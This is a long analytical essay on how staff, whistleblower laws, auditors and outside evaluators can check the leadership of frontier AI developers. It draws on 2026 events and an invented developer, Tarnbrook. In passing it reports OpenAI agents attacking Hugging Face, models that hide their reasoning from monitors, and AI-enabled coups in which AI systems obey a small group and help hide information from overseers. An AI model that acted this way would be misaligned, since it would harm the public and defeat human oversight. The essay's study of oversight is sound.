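Even if the union wins the vote, the British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* limits its legal bargaining rights to pay, hours and holidays. Google has likewise argued that its military contracts are outside the scope of bargaining. The union has a better chance of winning a right for staff to refuse a project than a ban on selling to an army, because a right to refuse is closer to an ordinary condition of employment. But if only a few people used that right, Google could give their work to someone else.

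Google has also let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Parliament therefore deserves the credit for this change, rather than the staff.

The clearest success came from two resignations. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, told Google in a formal disclosure in September that his contract barred him from criticising the company for life, but nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work, and on October 21 he published the clause, the same day Liguori described her own clause to the BBC. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google then dropped the lifelong restriction for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime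 Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

Google had heard the same complaint privately a month earlier, so the publicity almost certainly led to the concession. But the concession was small. It didn't change existing contracts, although Steinhorn reports that Google was considering amending them too, or the Pentagon deal that had led both researchers to resign.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

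The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They did not ask their employers to stop anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be used if a slowdown ever became necessary.

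This helps explain why executives could sign. A chief executive who supports a future slowdown for everyone gives up nothing today. The statement was more like a joint appeal by the industry than pressure from staff on their leaders, though employees could later quote it back to those leaders as a public promise.

OpenAI responded that it agreed the world might need to slow AI development at some point and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Sam Altman attributed the decision to the Hugging Face attack. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", and Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by mid-October.

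### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on September 8. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and his post had more than 115 million views within a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

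Losing his equity made him more believable, since he no longer gained anything when Anthropic's valuation rose. Few people follow such an example, because they would lose equity too. Losing one researcher would hardly delay a model, so his resignation put pressure on Anthropic almost entirely through publicity.

A few days later, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Coxon may have affected its timing or reception, but no public evidence shows that he changed Anthropic's plans. Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and an essay on so large a subject probably took more than four days to prepare.

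### Anthropic's draft bill

A law that decides who may order a developer to stop also changes the developer's governance. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill on this question.

Under the draft, the federal government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it had to persuade a federal judge in Washington. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the text barred every other federal agency from suspending a model's development or use.

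Wiblin found further obstacles in the leaked text. The government would have to prove that no milder measure would work, and the judge would not have to defer to its experts. An order would expire after 45 days, when the government would have to prove its case again. The draft would also have overridden state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those the states would lose, but no operative clause referred to that item, so as written the states would have kept that power.

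That power mattered at the time. Eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Wiblin and Zvi condemned the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives.

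Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, published a defence of the draft within days. He said it put proposals Anthropic had made publicly in June into legal language, and that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices that wanted to see such language. He argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress would reject any bill that left the states free to regulate. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model's internal use as well as its release, which even Zvi called a big improvement.

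Anthropic had good reason to fear an unrestrained federal government. The government had banned it from Pentagon work in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But that is a reason to let more than one official ask for a halt, since the Commerce Secretary could also abuse the power by refusing to use it against a favoured company. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court. A judge would still decide each case, which would address most of Anthropic's concern about abuse.

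Cimino promised to rewrite the parts on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the thresholds and work on stricter incident reporting. He did not promise to let states order a halt themselves. The text was still an early, private draft on November 5, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

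Criticism clearly caused these promises, because Cimino answered the objections one by one, but the known critics were outsiders. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to speak up, and some may have done so privately, but none is known to have objected by name. Anthropic had also circulated the draft privately, which made it hard for most of its staff to object before lawmakers saw it. Employees who want a say could ask the company to show staff its legislative proposals before sending them to Congress.

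### When staff protect the leader

Staff can use collective pressure against oversight as well as for it. OpenAI's employees used it against their board and succeeded, while later campaigns for limits at Google mostly failed. The OpenAI employees had an easier task in some ways, because they wanted to restore a familiar situation and had other jobs waiting. Staff who push for a slower release may reduce the value of their own shares if they succeed.

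The same thing could happen at Anthropic if the directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust dismissed Amodei. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more "Dario-pilled", or devoted to their founder, than people at other laboratories. This is an outsider's opinion of a competitor. The same employee also said that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising, partly because they worried about governance changes that would centralise power. The trustees should still expect many employees to side with Amodei, at least at first.

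Staff are more likely to support an overseer if they have promised to do so before a dispute arises over a particular leader. Anthropic's employees could, for example, publicly agree not to resign over a leader's dismissal until the directors had explained it. That would not stop anyone from leaving, but it would give the directors a few days to explain their decision, time that OpenAI's board did not have.

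### Whether automation will end staff leverage

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems can do the soldiers' and officials' work and obey a small group, the group no longer needs to persuade anyone. The argument applies on a smaller scale to an AI developer, whose chief executive has less to fear from a walkout once AI does most of the research.

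AI developers' own figures suggest that AI has begun to take over some of their staff's work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Both companies measured themselves and have reasons to present their products as capable, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work at both companies. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

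On a generous estimate, Tarnbrook's AI could do 26% of the team's work without help. If 30% of the people left, the team would then lose about 22% of its output, and the delay would be 1.7 months instead of 2.6. If AI did 90% of the work, the delay would be less than six days.

This arithmetic assumes that AI and people work in parallel, so that one can continue without the other. If people must choose every experiment and check every result, the whole project moves at their pace. Losing 30% of them would then still delay it by 2.6 months, even if AI did nine tenths of the work. The few who remained essential might gain leverage, because more work would depend on each of them. Staff leverage therefore depends largely on which tasks still need a person, and neither company's headline figure shows that.

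Employees also have leverage that does not depend on their labour, because they know what the company is doing and can tell a director, a regulator or the public. Automation weakens this leverage more slowly, since one well-placed witness may be enough. But a company with fewer researchers has fewer potential witnesses, and a leader could give the most sensitive work to AI systems that report only to him. Developers could train those systems to refuse to help hide information from overseers, though the leader may control the training.

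Judging by the available figures, researchers still had considerable leverage in late 2026, but Anthropic's figures rose so quickly that staff should not count on keeping it. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. They are right about the timing, but a right to refuse work would give staff little leverage if the company no longer needed their work. Staff could use some of their leverage to strengthen checks that do not depend on their labour, for instance by demanding that OpenAI give its safety committee its own analysts.

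## Reporting concerns and protection from retaliation

A single employee can warn a director that a leader is about to weaken the board's powers, while a walkout needs dozens of people. Directors depend on such warnings because the executives who propose a governance change usually also write the board's papers. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on senior staff for much of what they knew about Sam Altman. Employees have more legal protection now than they did then, but most of it covers reports of lawbreaking or catastrophic danger, and a leader can weaken an overseer without breaking the law or creating such a danger.

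### Where a report can go and where it can stop

Suppose an engineer at Tarnbrook, the invented developer, sees a draft agenda for a board meeting three weeks away. One item, titled "committee alignment", would replace the safety committee's veto over releases with a right to give advice. The directors have the authority to make this change, so it would break no law. The engineer suspects that the outside directors won't realise what they are voting on.

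An employee who is worried about a governance change can tell her manager, who may know a good reason for it. But he doesn't have to pass her concern on unless company policy requires it, and every manager above him can tone it down. If the chief executive wrote the proposal, her concern goes up the chain towards the person it is about.

An anonymous internal channel lets employees report concerns without going through their managers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to run one for staff who deal with the most serious safety risks. The developer must send the person who made the report a monthly update. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but withhold a report from anyone accused in it.

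A quarterly summary can come too late. If Tarnbrook sent its last one a week ago, the next may not arrive until nine weeks after the vote. The staff who run the channel can also bury a report by treating it as a personnel matter or reducing it to one vague line. And if only six people saw the agenda, the engineer will not stay anonymous for long.

Writing to an outside director is faster. A director who hears in time can demand the records, ask the board to postpone the item and warn the committee. But going over executives' heads can put an employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, says he received an "official HR warning" for sending directors a memo about weak security, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI dismissed him months later over a document he had shared with outside researchers.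 He says the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI treated the case as a leak.

An attorney general can demand documents, but has no duty to act on every tip and usually has no power over a lawful change to a company's committee. OpenAI is an exception, because its Foundation must notify California before it materially changes the authority of the Safety and Security Committee. A tip could reveal that the Foundation failed to do so. Staff can also tell the state what a company leaves out. In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI.

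A journalist can make the change public within days, which may be the only way to stop it in time. But journalists cannot force a company to hand over records, and the engineer would have the least legal protection if she went to one.

### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones because a company can no longer dismiss them. But until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity.

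Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Few people would risk that much to keep the right to say something they may never need to say. The secrecy clause also made it hard for colleagues, directors and regulators to find out that anyone had faced this choice.

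The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17, 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. He may not have read the passage, but he was responsible for a document he signed as chief executive.

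Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. It kept its ordinary confidentiality rules. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the retreat and note that the law offered little help.

That July, whistleblowers also complained about other OpenAI agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

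### The four demands of "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

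- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- They should set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They should support open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
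- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI met part of the first demand when it withdrew its exit terms. SB 53 later required part of the second, an anonymous channel whose reports reach the board. The third depends largely on how managers behave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI inside OpenAI had felt a "chilling effect".

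Companies have the most reason to resist the fourth demand, because an employee who loses an internal argument can always claim that the process failed. An independent organisation could decide whether the process had failed, but only if the company had already accepted the second demand in full.

### What the law protects in late 2026

No single US law protects all whistleblowers, and federal protection for private-sector staff generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report. The table shows the main rules for AI developers and the leading federal proposal.

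| Law and status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit, including a request for a quick court order, and lawyers' fees |
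| California's general whistleblower law, in force | All employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government bodies, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit for damages or reinstatement |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that had not passed by early November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security failures, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
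| EU Whistleblower Directive, due to cover the AI Act from August 2, 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | An internal channel, national authorities or EU bodies; the public in limited cases | National courts, where the employer must prove another reason for the punishment |

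SB 53's most serious limit is whom it covers. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, but the company lawyers, finance staff and assistants who prepare board papers, who are most likely to see a governance change coming, probably don't. California's general whistleblower law covers them only if they suspect that the company is breaking a rule. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

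If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees because companies rarely put in writing that they dismissed someone for making a report.

The federal bill would help more people. Republican and Democratic senators jointly introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect information given to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

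AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants three changes to close remaining gaps in the bill. The first would ban contracts that discourage reporting, as an SEC rule already does for reports about securities violations. The second would let a court step in as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. Under the present text, an employee gets relief only after winning the case, which may mean months without a salary. The third would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

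Congress has been slow to act on the bill. Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But the Senate had voted in July not to start debating the defence bill, partly because of a dispute over military action in Iran, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

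States have not filled the gap. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The European Commission opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. People can use it anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A researcher in San Francisco can also send a report, but would have trouble using European law to contest a dismissal in California, so the tool protects them mainly by keeping them anonymous.

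### A lawful change to a safety committee

None of these rules clearly protects the Tarnbrook engineer if she reports only that the committee will lose its veto, though a few more facts could change that.

| Law | The loss of the veto alone | What would strengthen her position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not protected | Tarnbrook's published safety framework promises committee approval, and the company releases a model without it or hides the change past the 30-day deadline |
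| California's general law | Not protected | She has reason to think that executives lied to a regulator about the change |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Uncertain | The committee was about to block a particular dangerous model |
| EU directive | Probably not protected | She works in the EU, and the change would defeat the purpose of the AI Act's safety rules |

A stock-market listing could help her. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. If Tarnbrook were listed and still told investors that the committee could stop a release, she could report that statement as misleading. Staff at Anthropic gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, if not earlier.

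She would therefore be wise to see a lawyer before she writes anything, and to describe any danger or false statement she knows of as well as the change. But she shouldn't have to wait for a violation, because by the time Tarnbrook releases a model without the committee's approval, the committee has already lost the power to stop it.

Lawmakers could close this gap by protecting any good-faith report to a director, trustee or regulator about a plan to weaken a safety body, even if the plan is lawful. Companies would have little reason to object to protecting reports to directors and trustees, since the information would stay with people who already owe the company a duty of loyalty. A developer could also put that protection in its employment contracts without waiting for a law.

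### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier". All three wanted the industry to keep models' reasoning visible.

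The Wall Street Journal gives the most detailed account, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

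Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, had helped the nonprofit METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some of the three researchers had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

The safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company gave each of them a different reason. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to avoid designs that hide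 a model's reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss it and removed company secrets first.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear.

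On October 8, the three fired safety researchers published a letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models and to keep talking openly with outside safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

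OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about monitoring models and was committed to embedding outside assessors. It said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

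Outsiders have not been able to verify who leaked to The Information, what the larger breach of trust was, or whether the researchers' safety work contributed to their dismissal. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

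Wiblin argues that OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though it dismissed all three people at the same hour. This is fair reason for suspicion, but one investigation can find different breaches by different people. OpenAI may also have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, including the risk of a defamation claim. Balesni himself said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people.

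The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because neither side can now produce a full record. They are weak evidence of leaking. Korbak calls them standard security practice in Silicon Valley, and Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email to send OpenAI's directors his memo about Altman in 2023. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason for the dismissals.

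Whatever the motive, the dismissals could discourage staff from reporting concerns. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible because staff cannot avoid a breach that the company will not describe. They also knew of an earlier case. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

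If the three sued under SB 53, they would have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. Greenblatt is not on the law's list of recipients, so their messages to him would probably not count. Their objections inside OpenAI might count if they reasonably believed that less visible reasoning created a catastrophic danger. OpenAI has declined to prove its reasons for the dismissals publicly, but it would have to prove them in court if the three showed that a protected report contributed.

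The Safety and Security Committee could settle part of this sooner, because the researchers addressed their letter to it. It could hire a lawyer with no ties to management to read the investigation file and publish a short conclusion on whether safety work played any part. Staff would then have more than the company's word to rely on, and OpenAI could still keep the technical details secret.

### Who uncovers wrongdoing and what happens to them

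Research on other industries suggests that boards and regulators miss a lot that employees know. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In its 2024 report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43% of roughly 1,900 frauds, and that about half of the tips came from employees.

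Employees who report misconduct often suffer serious consequences. Among employees whose names Dyck and colleagues knew, 82% said their company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. In a survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, 79% of American workers who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation.

Neither figure measures a safety researcher's chance of losing their job. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that became public, and the employees who were named may be those who suffered most. The survey recorded workers' perceptions and counted treatment milder than dismissal as retaliation. Fraud also has a clearer legal definition than the weakening of a safety committee, so people who report a governance change may find it harder to prove they were right.

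Rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. A reward would be hard to design for AI safety, because preventing a disaster recovers no money to share, and a large payment could tempt people to exaggerate.

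Boards can also learn from the number of reports they receive. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a large provider of reporting hotlines and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the hotlines did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, a board that receives no reports for a year should ask whether its staff trust the channel.

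There are no comparable figures for AI developers. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 2027, which should give the first rough count. The count will leave out people who stay silent and most of those who complain only inside their company.

### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

AI developers have good reasons for confidentiality. A rival company or a hostile government could use stolen technical details, and nobody can undo a leak. Free Press Journal reports that, only weeks before the dismissals, a man was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like its own employees' but did not share model architectures, because it thought they carried a high risk of leaking.

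A leak meant to improve safety can backfire. After the article about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a technique makes models both stronger and harder to understand, publishing how it works could help competitors copy it. Leaks also give executives a reason to share less with their staff, so fewer people can notice a problem.

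These arguments apply much more strongly to technical designs than to governance. The Tarnbrook engineer can explain what will happen to the committee without revealing any code. Companies could therefore let staff tell any director, mission guardian or regulator about changes to oversight, and keep tighter rules for model designs and security flaws. When a report needs both kinds of information, the employee could give the technical part to a lawyer who has company clearance to see it and whom management cannot dismiss.

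The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees from liability if they give a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected breach of law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of serious danger.

Staff who work with outside investigators also need written rules. OpenAI could have given Korbak and METR an approved messaging system that kept every message, along with a list of subjects that required permission to discuss. An honest researcher could then have proved what he had shared, and OpenAI could have traced a real leak without asking anyone to unlock a personal phone.

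Companies should also be slower to dismiss people who have recently raised concerns. A developer could require an independent director to review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has made a safety report in the past year. It could still suspend a suspected leaker's access to secret material on the same day. The review would cost a few weeks' salary, and would stop an executive from removing a witness before the directors had heard the evidence.

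## Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators

A chief executive can dismiss an employee who raises a concern, but not an evaluator who works for someone else. The executive can still decide whether to give the evaluator access, and often what it may see and publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI opened more of their work to outsiders, and Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Most of these arrangements cover models or incidents, and only a few would reveal a governance change.

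### Testing, auditing and giving orders

An evaluator tests what a model can do, an auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules, and a regulator can order the company to change. People often call all of this auditing, which makes developers look more closely supervised than they are.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and the companies that build them, has said that its own early work was not auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. Its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was more open but still narrow. METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days' access to the model and ran five tasks, and that Anthropic could edit the published summary. METR said it had not set out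 to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

| | Testing a model | Auditing a company | Ordering it to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Illinois's yearly audit, from 2028 | The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act |
| Access | The model, for a short period | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | Documents and, if necessary, the model and its source code |
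| Who pays | METR's donors; the developer supplies the access | The developer | The public |
| Who can end it | Either side | The developer can probably change auditors, but must have one | The Commission |
| Who sees the findings | Anthropic first, then the public | The developer and the state; the public gets a redacted version | The Commission and the company |
| What follows from a bad result | Nothing automatic | Recommendations, and perhaps a lawsuit by the state | Restrictions on the model, or a fine |

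A model can do well in tests even when oversight at the company that developed it is failing. If Tarnbrook, the invented developer, abolished its safety committee on the morning of a test, the model's scores would be the same.

### An internal auditor who reports to the board

A company can also create its own auditor. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed an internal team that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, instead of to the chief executive. Without such a team, part-time directors learn about risks mainly from the executives taking them. A chief risk officer would tell the board how dangerous a model was, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate. Most listed companies already divide the work this way, but Schuett found no sign of an internal audit team at any leading AI developer.

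Suppose Tarnbrook's safety framework requires the head of safety to sign off every release. In March the chief executive tells the release team to treat the signature as optional, without changing the framework. An internal auditor would check each release in the deployment logs for a signed approval and find two without one. The auditor would then interview the release team and learn of the instruction. The auditor would report this to the audit committee, and the chief executive could dispute the report but not withhold it.

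Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, treat a release without the required sign-off as grounds for an immediate review outside the yearly plan. Such a review takes six to eight weeks. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so if the company waited for the yearly audit, three more models could reach the public before anyone noticed the missing sign-off.

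Audits of governance are relatively cheap, since they rely mostly on documents and interviews, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit agency that suffered a data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Tarnbrook's auditor should therefore also check that somebody ran the tests behind each signature.

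Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can find informal ways to influence internal auditors. The board can reduce this risk by taking charge of hiring, paying and dismissing the head of internal audit. Anthropic's audit committee consists of independent directors, so it could do this now. At OpenAI, the auditor should also report to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who does not sit on the company's board. Whoever the auditor reports to, internal audit cannot call a properly approved change a breach. If Tarnbrook's directors properly voted to make the signature optional, the auditor could only tell them what the change had done.

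### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. The company's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

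METR is more independent. It takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses the access and computing credits they provide, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

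METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could say.

METR's right to report on company practices makes its arrangement unusually useful for detecting governance changes. If executives stopped sending test results to the board, METR's staff might hear about it from colleagues and could publish what they learned. But their main job is to assess risks from AI, and the announced terms don't give them a seat in board meetings.

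On November 5, METR published two reports from an assessment that is separate from the embedding and began before it. METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

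The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more awkward for Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the reports as her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

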